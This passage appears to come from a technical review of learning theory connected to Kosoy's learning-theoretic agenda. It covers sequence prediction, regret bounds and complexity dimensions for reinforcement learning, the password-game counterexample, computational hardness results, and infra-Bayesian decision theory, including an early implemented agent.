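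Straight-line programs capture patterns that follow one another. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) deals with patterns that interleave, as in a log that records 20 machines in rotation, where every twentieth entry belongs to the same machine. Kosoy describes such a sequence by equations, each of which either fixes one symbol or makes two evenly spaced subsequences equal. If *m* equations are enough, a polynomial-time predictor makes at most about *m* log *n* mistakes. However, Kosoy found no useful limit on the predictor's memory, so it may have to store much of the history.

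Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction III*, gets the memory under control by making the language weaker. Rules in this version interleave strings in layers, and every layer has to use one of a few permitted widths, such as two or three strings at a time. For highly structured sequences, the running time is almost proportional to the length and the memory grows only as a power of its logarithm. The limit on memory contains the factor

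(log₂(2*rn*))^|*R*|,

where *r* is the largest permitted width and |*R*| is the number of permitted widths. For a million symbols and a largest width of five, this factor is about 23 with one permitted width and about 12,600 with three. Kosoy leaves open whether expressiveness must cost this much or a better method would avoid it.

These papers provide working examples of what the frugal universal prior requires: a preference for short compositional descriptions, feasible computation and a proven rate of learning. Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor covers far more sources of data than Kosoy's algorithms, which exploit a specific structure, but it may be too slow to use.

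These results are still far from a model of an agent, because the sequences contain no noise and the predictor takes no actions. Excluding noise matters a lot. A sequence of coin tosses has so few long repetitions that the number of factors is about *n*/log₂ *n*, which makes the limit on mistakes no better than *n*. Kosoy sees no barrier in principle to extending the results to random processes and to agents that seek rewards, and has some leads for both.

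### One language for every domain?

Perhaps no single language suits every domain. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, every method of prediction does equally well on average if all possible answers to unseen cases are equally likely. Any successful learner therefore assumes something about its world, and a workshop, a protein and a piece of music may call for different assumptions.

Kosoy's own work contains a small case of this problem. The first paper also measures a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest automaton that can compute each symbol from its position, written in a chosen number base. A sequence that is simple in base 2 may be complicated in base 3, and we can rarely tell from real data which base to use. In Solomonoff's theory, changing languages has a limited effect because a short program can translate between them. Weak languages may be unable to run such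 translators, so the choice of language can matter much more.

Kosoy solved this problem with a broader language, straight-line programs. If a small automaton can compute each term of a sequence by reading the digits of its position from left to right, in any base, then the sequence also has a fairly small straight-line program. The question is how much broader the language can get before learning becomes infeasible.

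*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) rejects the assumption that all answers are equally likely and gives simpler ones more weight. It shows that some algorithms then do well on every structured classification problem, but these algorithms are computable only in the limit. This answers the no-free-lunch objection in principle, but not for learners with limited time.

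Kosoy's main evidence for those is that neural networks succeed with text, sound and images. Kosoy told Petillo that the properties they exploit must therefore be very general and should have a simple mathematical description. Kosoy's guess is compositionality. Others have made a similar guess in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, a position paper listed among the 2025 publications of the research initiative MIT Quest. A function is compositionally sparse if it combines simpler functions that each depend on only a few inputs.

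The success of one family of algorithms is good evidence that different domains have something in common, but weaker evidence that a short formal language can capture it. Engineers have adapted networks to different kinds of data by trial and error, and what the domains share could be too messy to write down concisely. Success at prediction is also weak evidence that planning with the learned model is feasible. Kosoy accepts that the right language may combine several of the candidates, but a combination could lose the efficiency of its parts, just as each lamp on the panel is easy to understand but finding the best setting for all 400 is NP-hard.

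## How fast a general learner could learn

A language with short descriptions of huge worlds helps an agent only if the agent can find the right description from a realistic amount of experience. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that even the best possible tabular bound grows with the square root of the number of states, so tabular bounds don't help when the world is huge. Theorists have therefore looked for a number that measures how much the agent has to learn, regardless of the world's size. They call it a dimension, by analogy with the *d* unknown weights of a linear bandit.

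### Features instead of states

The linear MDP extends the linear bandit to actions with lasting consequences. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a version in which the agent acts in episodes of *H* steps, after which the world resets. Each state-action pair has *d* known features. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights.

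Suppose a patient can be in any of a billion conditions, but every treatment sets off a known mixture of ten biological processes. Each process leads to its own distribution over the patient's next condition. The doctor does not know these distributions, but to choose a treatment, the doctor only needs to learn how good the outcome of each process is on average, which is ten numbers for each step of the treatment.

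After each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, using least squares at each step to predict the reward plus the best value available in the next state. It adds a bonus for combinations of features that it has rarely tried, then acts on the resulting estimates. Jin and colleagues proved that its regret after *T* steps is about √(*d*³*H*³*T*), ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features and ten-step episodes, that averages 0.1 per step after 100 million steps. Neither this figure nor the computing time depends on how many conditions the patient could be in.

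*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about *dH*√*T* over *T* steps. An algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) matches this rate over long runs, but its bound has an extra term of *d*^7·*H*^8. With ten features (*d*) and ten steps per episode (*H*), the extra term is larger than *dH*√*T* until about 10^25 episodes.

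The model's main weakness is that somebody has to supply the features. A low-rank MDP has the same kind of structure, but the agent has to discover the features itself. A simple world can also require many features. Suppose the workshop's 20 machines are independent and each is either running or broken. A linear MDP needs at least as many features as the rank of the full transition table, and the ranks of independent parts multiply. If each machine's transition table has rank two, the workshop needs at least 2^20 features, or about a million.

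### Counting possible surprises

Russo and Van Roy introduced a more general measure, the eluder dimension, in 2013. An action is independent of earlier actions if two hypotheses in the class make nearly the same predictions for all the earlier actions but different predictions for this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it. It limits how often a learner can fit its past data well and still be badly wrong about its next action.

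For a linear bandit with *d* weights, the eluder dimension is about *d*, because tests in *d* different directions determine the weights. For a lock with a million combinations, it is almost a million, because whichever combinations have failed, two hypotheses can agree on all of them and disagree about the next. The same class is much easier for a learner that only classifies examples, because the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases it can label in every possible way, is one. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) extended the use of the eluder dimension from bandits to regret bounds for MDPs.

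In an MDP, the learner's hypotheses can be value functions, like the table in Q-learning, instead of models of the world. If a value function is correct, the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. The Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of this equation.

*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) applies the idea of independence to these residuals. Each policy leads the agent to its own distribution of states. The Bellman-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of such distributions in which each one reveals an error in some candidate that would be almost undetectable under the earlier ones.

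Suppose each machine in the workshop has its own two controls and the total reward is the sum of what the machines earn. The value of a joint action is then a sum of 20 separate values, so 80 numbers are enough to describe it (20 machines, two conditions, two actions). The Bellman-eluder dimension is about 80, ignoring logarithms, compared with the million features the linear MDP needed.

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi proved that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples polynomial in this dimension and the other relevant quantities. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. Their main algorithm requires that the class contain the true value function and be closed under one step of planning. The result covers tabular and linear MDPs and some problems with hidden states.

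### The decision-estimation coefficient

A small eluder-type dimension is sufficient for fast learning but not always necessary, as *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) points out. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), Foster, Kakade and colleagues therefore proposed the decision-estimation coefficient, which gives both lower and upper bounds.

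The coefficient is the value of a game. The learner has a current guess about the world and chooses a decision, possibly at random. An opponent chooses the true world from the class. The learner pays the regret of the decision in that world, minus a credit for any evidence that the guess was wrong:

dec(γ) = min(p) max(M) E[regret of π in M − γ · D²(M(π), G(π))]

- p is the learner's distribution over decisions π.
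- M is the true world and G is the learner's guess.
- D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different the observations after π would be in the two worlds.
- γ sets how much the evidence is worth.

If the coefficient is small, any world in which the learner loses a lot also produces evidence against the guess. The matching algorithm estimates a model from its data, uses it as the guess, solves the game and acts on the solution. For a class of *N* models, its regret is at most about the larger of dec(γ)·*T* and γ·log *N*, with the best γ. With *A* unrelated actions, the coefficient is about *A*/γ, so the regret bound is about √(*AT* log *N*).

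The lower bound has nearly the same form but lacks the factor log *N*, the cost of estimating the model. How much this matters depends on the problem. The table ignores logarithms and some factors of *H*:

| Problem | Lower bound from the coefficient | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| *A* unrelated actions | √(*AT*) | √(*AT*) |
| Tabular MDP | √(*HSAT*) | √(*HSAT*) |
| Linear bandit | √(*dT*) | *d*√*T* |
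| Linear MDP | √(*dT*) | *d*√*T* |
| MDP in which only the optimal values are linear | 2^*d* | 2^*d* |

The last row shows how much the speed of learning depends on the exact assumption. Learning is fast when the rewards and transitions are linear, but it can take exponentially long when only the optimal values are linear.

Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, closed the other general gaps between the upper and lower bounds but left open the gap due to estimation. The lower-bound proofs compare only two worlds at a time, so they don't account for the difficulty of telling many worlds apart. Kosoy had listed a canonical dimension for reinforcement learning as an open problem and later credited this line of work with significant progress. Appel and Kosoy have extended the coefficient to infra-Bayesian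 agents.

Even for bandits, no simple dimension can determine how hard every class is to learn. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves this for every dimension that a finite set of actions and hypotheses can certify to be large, such as the VC and eluder dimensions. The proof takes a class with a large dimension and adds one action whose reward encodes which of the other actions is best. A learner then needs at most two tries, but the same finite set still certifies that the dimension is large. The proof does not cover quantities like the decision-estimation coefficient, though the paper notes that the gap between the coefficient's upper and lower bounds can be arbitrarily large.

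### A 20-bit password

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a password game to show that an environment with a short description is not always fast to learn. An agent sits at a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and sees the digits it has entered so far. After 20 digits, the terminal compares them with a secret password. If they are wrong, the screen clears and the agent starts again. If they are right, the agent reaches a winning state, the only state that gives any reward. There it receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it keeps pressing 0, and pressing 1 restarts the game.

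There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible passwords, and a failed attempt rules out only one of them. If all are equally likely, an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or about 10.5 million steps at 20 steps per attempt. An agent that knew the password would earn 1 on almost every one of those steps, so the regret is also about 10.5 million, which is the lowest average any algorithm can achieve.

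Yet this world has a very short description, consisting of a few rules and 20 bits. It has no traps, and its diameter is only 39. The longest path starts after one wrong digit, when the agent must enter 19 more digits and then the correct 20. Tabular bounds do allow for the long search, because the game has 2^20 states.

Kosoy uses the game to refute a natural hope, that some algorithm might have regret of at most about

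*K*^α · τ^β · *T*^δ,

where *K* is the length of the shortest description of the world, τ is its diameter, and the exponents are constants with δ below 1. *K* measures how much information the agent has to learn, and Russo and Van Roy had shown that regret in bandits grows with the square root of the information in the prior. With such a bound, any world with a short description and a small diameter would be quick to learn, however many states it had.

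A password of 20 bits is too short to refute this. Suppose the rules take 100 bits, α and β are 1, and δ is ½. The formula then gives 120 × 39 × √10,500,000, or about 15 million, which is more than the actual loss. With a 100-bit password, *K* is 200 and τ is 199. In 2^100 steps, the agent can try only 1% of the passwords, so it will probably lose nearly all of the available reward, about 1.3 × 10^30. Under the formula, the loss should be at most 4.5 × 10^19. With larger constants, the formula still fails, but at longer passwords, because the loss over 2^*n* steps for an *n*-bit password grows as 2^*n*, while the formula grows only as 2^(δ*n*) times a power of *n*.

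The agent learns slowly because each attempt gives it so little information. The first failure gives it about 0.0000014 bits. If the terminal confirmed each digit separately, the agent could find all 20 within a few hundred steps. The decision-estimation coefficient reflects this difference. If the current guess is that no password works, the opponent can always choose a password that the agent will almost certainly miss. When each attempt counts as one decision, the coefficient stays above zero until γ reaches about 524,000.

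An extra factor of 2^*K* would rescue the bound, but for a world with a 1,000-bit description that factor is about 10^301.

### Separating structure from chance

People cannot guess long passwords either, and nobody considers this a failure of intelligence. Kosoy proposes a theory that does not count this inability as a failure to learn.

The agent's regret depends on how the theorist describes the game. With 2^20 hypotheses, one for each password, the best agent has a Bayesian regret of about 10.5 million. But the theorist could also use a single hypothesis in which 20 coin tosses choose the password before play begins. The best agent then behaves the same way and earns the same reward, but its regret is zero because the benchmark agent knows the rules but not the outcome of the tosses. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and aleatoric uncertainty is what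 remains once the hypothesis is known. A sensible bound would require the agent to remove only the epistemic uncertainty, so the theory needs a principled way to separate the two.

Kosoy looks for one in algorithmic statistics, which divides the description of an object into a model and noise. The survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) traces the idea to a 1974 talk by Andrey Kolmogorov in Tallinn. A string can be described by a program *p* that halts on all inputs, together with an input *y* on which *p* produces the string. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest such *p* for which the combined length of *p* and *y* is within *c* bits of the shortest possible description. The program holds the string's structure, leaving the random part to the input.

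For a million coin tosses, *p* can simply print its input, so the string has very high complexity but almost no sophistication. In the password game, the natural *p* is the 100 bits of rules, and *y* is the password. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound such as

*P*^α · 2^(η(*K* + *c* − *P*)) · τ^β · *T*^δ,

where *P* is the sophistication of the world and η is another constant. Only the random bits appear in the exponent. For a world with 10,000 bits of structure and 20 random bits, the exponential factor is about 1,000 if η is ½ and *c* is negligible. If all the bits counted as random, it would be 2^5,010.

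This bound is a conjecture that Kosoy gives as an example of what one might hope to prove, and the right choice of *c* is open. A more ambitious version adds a factor for the dimension of a family of MDPs, so it could cover transition probabilities that no finite description specifies exactly.

The definition of structure also has a serious problem. A short program can treat its input as another program, run it for a billion steps and print the result. It always halts, so it can serve as *p* for any world that a fast program describes, provided *c* is large enough to cover its length. All 10,000 bits of the world's rules then move into *y* and count as random, so the bound is again exponential in almost the whole description. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that algorithmic statistics "does not study strings in the physical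 world".

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) offer a definition that accounts for limited computing time. From the programs that can compute the probability of the data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy. The time limit rules out the general-purpose program, because computing the probability of an output would mean checking what the program does with an astronomical number of inputs.

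Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, which is the right result for a learner that cannot break the generator. Epiplexity can also exceed the information in a world's rules. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules for cells on a grid give rise to objects that move and collide. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, but a limited one has to learn about the objects.

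Epiplexity looks like a better basis than sophistication for Kosoy's bound, but it applies to fixed data, not to an agent that chooses what to observe. The theory is also young, and so far Finzi and colleagues have proved only that, if one-way functions exist, epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data.

### Learning from few samples can still take too long

These dimensions don't measure how much computation a learner needs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends treating sample bounds as targets and checking separately whether an algorithm can reach them in feasible time. For several classes, theorists have proved under standard assumptions that no algorithm can reach them in feasible time.

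One such class consists of MDPs with deterministic transitions and few actions, in which the optimal values are linear in known features. A polynomial number of trials is enough to learn these MDPs. But Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no randomised algorithm can learn them in polynomial time unless NP = RP, meaning that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Their proof turns logic puzzles into MDPs of this kind. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, showed that if randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve these puzzles, the learning time must grow exponentially with the number of features and the horizon.

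Unknown features can cause the same difficulty. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) describes a subclass of low-rank MDPs that an agent can explore thoroughly with few samples but not in polynomial time. This result assumes that continuous Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard.

Brukhim and colleagues built an even starker example, similar to the panel of lamps and switches in the previous section. Their bandit has one special button, one button for every possible setting of the switches, and an equally long row of numbered buttons. The digits of the special button's reward encode the panel's wiring. If some setting lights all the lamps, the button for the first such setting gives a reward that encodes the number of one of the numbered buttons, which gives a reward of 1. With unlimited computing time, the learner can work out the setting from the wiring, so two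 presses reveal the best button. No polynomial-time algorithm can find that button for every panel unless RP = NP.

In this example, a computer can quickly find a hypothesis that fits the data and the best action for any given hypothesis, but learning is still infeasible. Assuming RP ≠ NP, this confirms Kosoy's suspicion that a frugal universal prior needs more than efficient planning for each hypothesis.

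A better algorithm can sometimes close the gap. In a linear bandit whose actions form a polytope, it is hard to find the most optimistic action. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) avoids that search by drawing one set of weights at random from the learner's current beliefs and taking the best action for those weights. Finding that action requires only linear programming.

Researchers have also made progress under linear Bellman completeness, the assumption that one step of planning turns any linear value function into another linear one. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) calls this setting one of the most striking examples of the gap between sample efficiency and computational efficiency, because the earlier sample-efficient methods required intractable searches. Efficient algorithms now exist for deterministic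 transitions and for a fixed number of actions. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic worlds in which the values of every policy are linear, but describes the gap under that assumption as largely unexplored.

A realistic model could therefore guarantee that learning time depends on the world's structure rather than its size. It could not guarantee finding arbitrary secrets quickly, and it would need both a small dimension and an algorithm that runs in feasible time. Kosoy's sequence predictors already have guarantees of this kind for highly structured sequences without noise. For agents that act, most results so far require the learner's hypothesis class to contain the true world or its true value function, which is a demanding condition for a learner much smaller than its world.

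## A world too large for the learner to model

A learner derives predictions from its hypotheses, compares them with the data and plans using the result, so each hypothesis must need less computation than the learner itself. Modeling the real world exactly would take far more computation, because the world contains the learner's own hardware, as well as people and machines that may be as complex as the learner. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that any family of models that includes an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. The problem is therefore nonrealizable for any feasible learner in the physical world.

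### Why a learner cannot contain itself

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gave another reason, which does not depend on the size of the world. If an agent had a perfect model of itself, it could look up what it was about to do and then do the opposite. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) calls this limit irreflexivity. The limit affects any AI system that rewrites its own code or deals with agents that predict it. If another agent has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of that agent, because his model would include a perfect model of himself.

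A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that a learner must be able to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown rule gives every network a number, which is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group in which no two points are linked. Both are NP-hard to compute. But a learner that can choose the network can tell the rules apart by asking about one in which all *n* points are linked, since the answer is *n* under the first rule and 1 under the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people could specify and a machine could learn is likely to contain the exact universe. The learner in the example also gains little from identifying the rule, since it still cannot compute the rule's answer for a large network.

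### Confident and wrong

Missing the exact truth would not matter much if the nearest hypothesis always led to good decisions. A bird with two levers and two hypotheses shows that it may not:

| | Left lever gives seeds | Right lever gives seeds |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 80% | 60% |
| Second hypothesis | 20% | 90% |
| Truth | 55% | 70% |

Suppose the bird gives the hypotheses equal weight and always steps on the lever that looks better. It starts with the right lever, which is in fact better. Ten steps typically bring seven seeds. Each seed multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 60/90, and each failure multiplies them by 40/10, so the odds rise to about 3.7 to 1. The left lever now looks better, so the bird switches.

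On the left lever, each seed multiplies the odds by four and each failure divides them by four. After 100 steps with 55 seeds, the odds grow by another factor of about a million. The bird is now almost certain of the first hypothesis and loses 0.15 seeds per step for the rest of its life. Returning to the right lever for a while would only strengthen its belief. Bayes' rule favours the hypothesis that best predicts the observations, and here that hypothesis is wrong about which lever is better.

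A Bayesian's predictions may also never settle. In an example from Gelb, an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side. If heads and tails alternated, the agent would settle on one half, the best approximation among its hypotheses.

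A richer hypothesis class can help even when none of its hypotheses fits the whole world. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a sequence in which every second bit is the same and no program can compute the others. Solomonoff's method has no hypothesis for the whole sequence, but it still learns to predict the regular bits. It was an open question whether the method also does this when those bits are only usually the same.

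### Paying for the distance to the truth

Learning theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it does not assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth. A typical agnostic bound lets regret grow in proportion to the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis:

regret after *T* steps ≤ ordinary bound + *c* · ε · *T*,

where ε is the distance and *c* depends on the problem. For levers, *c* can be 2. If a hypothesis is never wrong by more than ε about any lever, it overrates the lever it recommends by at most ε and underrates the best one by at most ε, so following it costs at most 2ε per step. The bird's nearest hypothesis has an ε of 0.25, which allows a loss of 0.5 per step. With an ε of 0.01, the allowance would be 0.02 per step, or 20,000 seeds over a million steps.

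When actions have lasting effects, *c* can grow with the diameter of the MDP. With a diameter of 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of one per cent in the transition probabilities is enough to make the guarantee vacuous.

Appel and Kosoy also object that most work on this approach concerns model-free methods, which learn the values of actions without a model of the world. They add that it typically requires the approximation to be good in every state, whereas realistic approximations work in some regions and fail in others. For example, a model of the workshop might be excellent except during power cuts. Its worst-case error would then depend on the power cuts, even if they last an hour a year.

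Another approach lets an adversary change the rewards between rounds and compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. This works for some bandit problems, but the rewards within each round must still have a simple form, such as a linear one. In problems with states, the regret can be exponential in the length of an episode.

### A set of distributions as a hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero. A Bayesian hypothesis must also give probabilities for the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are zero, and the odd bits may then be anything, even uncomputable.

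In a decision problem, a hypothesis *M* assigns to each action *a* a set of distributions over outcomes, *M*(*a*). Technically, this is a credal set: it is closed and convex, so it includes every mixture of its members. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and the value of the hypothesis is the best such guarantee:

*v*(*M*) = max(*a*) min(μ in *M*(*a*)) E[reward of *a* under μ].

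A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution of outcomes always lies in its set. The distribution may change from round to round and may depend on what the agent did before. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since "at least 60%" and "at least 50%" are compatible. The regret against a true hypothesis is

*T* · *v*(*M*) − expected total reward,

in the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. A learner with low regret against every hypothesis in its class therefore earns, in the long run, at least as much as the strongest true one guarantees.

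Suppose the left lever's chance of giving seeds now drifts between 50% and 60%, and the right lever's between 60% and 80%, in ways the bird cannot predict. The bird's hypotheses have the form "left gives seeds at least *x* of the time, and right at least *y*", with *x* and *y* in steps of 10%. Every hypothesis with *x* up to 50% and *y* up to 60% is true, and the strongest of them guarantees 0.6 seeds per step.

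To reach this level, the bird can mostly use the lever with the better average so far and try the other one less and less often. The right lever's average cannot stay below 0.6 for long, so the bird will keep favoring the left lever only if it does at least as well. If the right lever averages 0.7, the bird earns about 0.7, although it is guaranteed only 0.6. A Bayesian with more hypotheses might do as well here, but the theorems about it would not cover chances that drift in an unknown way.

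The infra-Bayesian agent can also have a prior over its hypotheses. It then averages their worst-case values instead of their ordinary expected values.

Updating these beliefs is harder than in the Bayesian case. If the agent applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in a set, it may abandon a plan that was best at the start. Kosoy illustrated the problem to Filan with a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, but after heads, paying looks like a loss of $100.

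Infra-Bayesian theory therefore attaches two numbers to each distribution. The scale factor is the prior probability of the branch the agent is in, and the constant is the value of the branches that did not happen. After heads, the scale factor is 0.5. For an agent that pays, the constant is $500,000, so paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 500,000, or $499,950. Refusing is worth $0, so the agent keeps to its plan and pays.

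Gelb uses another predictor to compare the two theories. Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to be yes, and can predict how its opponent will answer. It asks one of them. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answers have no influence on which question Omega asks, expects to gain five cents per bet. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way in which Omega might choose. She declines to bet because she would expect to lose money in the worst case. If Omega chose at random, she would miss out on an expected gain of five cents per bet.

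### Bounds for imprecise bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the regret bound for the variant of the linear bandit that served as a toy test of infra-Bayesian learning. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. The expected number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

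Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the plausible set substantially, then picks again. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with time, its regret after *N* rounds is at most

(*R*/*S*) · *D*_Z² · *D*_W^(5/6) · √*N*.

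- *D*_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses.
- *D*_W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome.
- *R* is a generalised condition number. It is large if some differences between hypotheses barely show in the outcomes.
- *S* is the sine of an angle. It is small if the set of permitted averages only grazes the edge of the set of possible ones.

The classical theory has no counterpart to *R* and *S*, but Kosoy has shown that any bound of this general form must depend on them.

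For an ordinary linear bandit with *d* weights, the formula gives *d*²√*N*, which is *d* times the best possible rate. In Kosoy's medical example, a doctor chooses doses every month for a patient with three symptoms. Studies predict two of the symptoms, up to some unknown traits of the patient, and nobody can predict the third. Here *S* is 1, *R* is at most 12, *D*_Z is 10 and *D*_W is 5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only after about 21 million months, or 1.75 million years. The algorithm may learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

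The theorem also requires hypotheses that fix certain averages exactly, so it does not cover the bird's "at least 60%". Kosoy found that simple hypotheses like the bird's often have poor bounds when there are many actions.

### A robust decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy extend the decision-estimation coefficient to hypotheses that are sets. The ordinary coefficient measures how much a learner can lose in worlds that its data barely distinguish from its current estimate. With sets, the measure of distance between hypothesis and estimate has to be one-sided. If the estimate lies inside a hypothesis's set, the data cannot be evidence against that hypothesis, however large the set is. Appel and Kosoy also give partial weight to hypotheses that are somewhat too far from the estimate, because their regret proof failed with a sharp cutoff.

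The algorithm gets its estimates from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that bets against any forecast outside the set it allows, so a true hypothesis would profit steadily from bad forecasts. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep profiting forever, and this limits the total error. With *n* hypotheses, the total error stays below ln(2*n*/δ) with probability 1 − δ, which is close to what Bayesian updating achieves when the hypothesis class contains the truth.

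Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, and the action yields 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is too high but still consistent with the hypothesis. The market therefore includes a pessimistic trader, who profits whenever forecasts overestimate the reward.

The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they determine which classes a learner can master, meaning that its regret grows no faster than *T* raised to some power below 1. For imprecise linear bandits, the new bound is proportional to *D*_Z instead of *D*_Z². In the medical example, this reduces the wait from 1.75 million years to about 6,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

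The theory also covers tabular MDPs in which each action leads to a set of distributions over next states. The regret bound for *T* episodes of *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions, is about *H*√(*S*³*AT*). The best earlier bound grew as *T*^(2/3). If both use the same scale for rewards, the new bound is smaller once *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves √*T* regret in this setting without seeing which distribution the environment chose.

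### The first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. To keep the computation small, the agent stores only the corners of each set, since the worst case always occurs at a corner. The agent handles problems without states.

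In ordinary two-armed bandits with a single-element set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian, as it should. In the second test, an unknown mechanism reset each arm's chance of paying at every step, between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees 0.4 per step and loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the first. A Bayesian whose prior favours the first arm can lose 0.5, but Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

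The third test was Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1. A second, closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. However, Aryal and colleagues had given the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

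The last test did involve learning. One arm paid 1 point with a 70% chance and the other with a 30% chance, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm occasionally cost 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probabilities to risky and safe worlds, and planned for the worse of the two:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
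|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. Each choice of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose it 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows linearly with time, and they leave larger hypothesis classes and problems with several steps to future work.

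### How strong are the guarantees?

Dávid Matolcsi, who wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* and a companion piece, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, judges the general guarantees so far to be "pretty weak". The argument starts from a flaw in the classical guarantees. Suppose action *b* is always worse than action *a*, and a policy takes *b* until its observations stop strictly alternating between 0 and 1, then takes *a* forever. In any bandit, where observations under a repeated action are independent, the chance of 20 alternating observations is at most one in a million. The policy therefore has very low regret in every bandit, but it takes *b* forever in a world where the observations really do alternate.

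A broader class has the same problem with a different sequence. Except by an unlikely accident, no POMDP with finitely many states produces a sequence that marks the square-free numbers (those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1). A policy that learns all such POMDPs can therefore still fail on this sequence.

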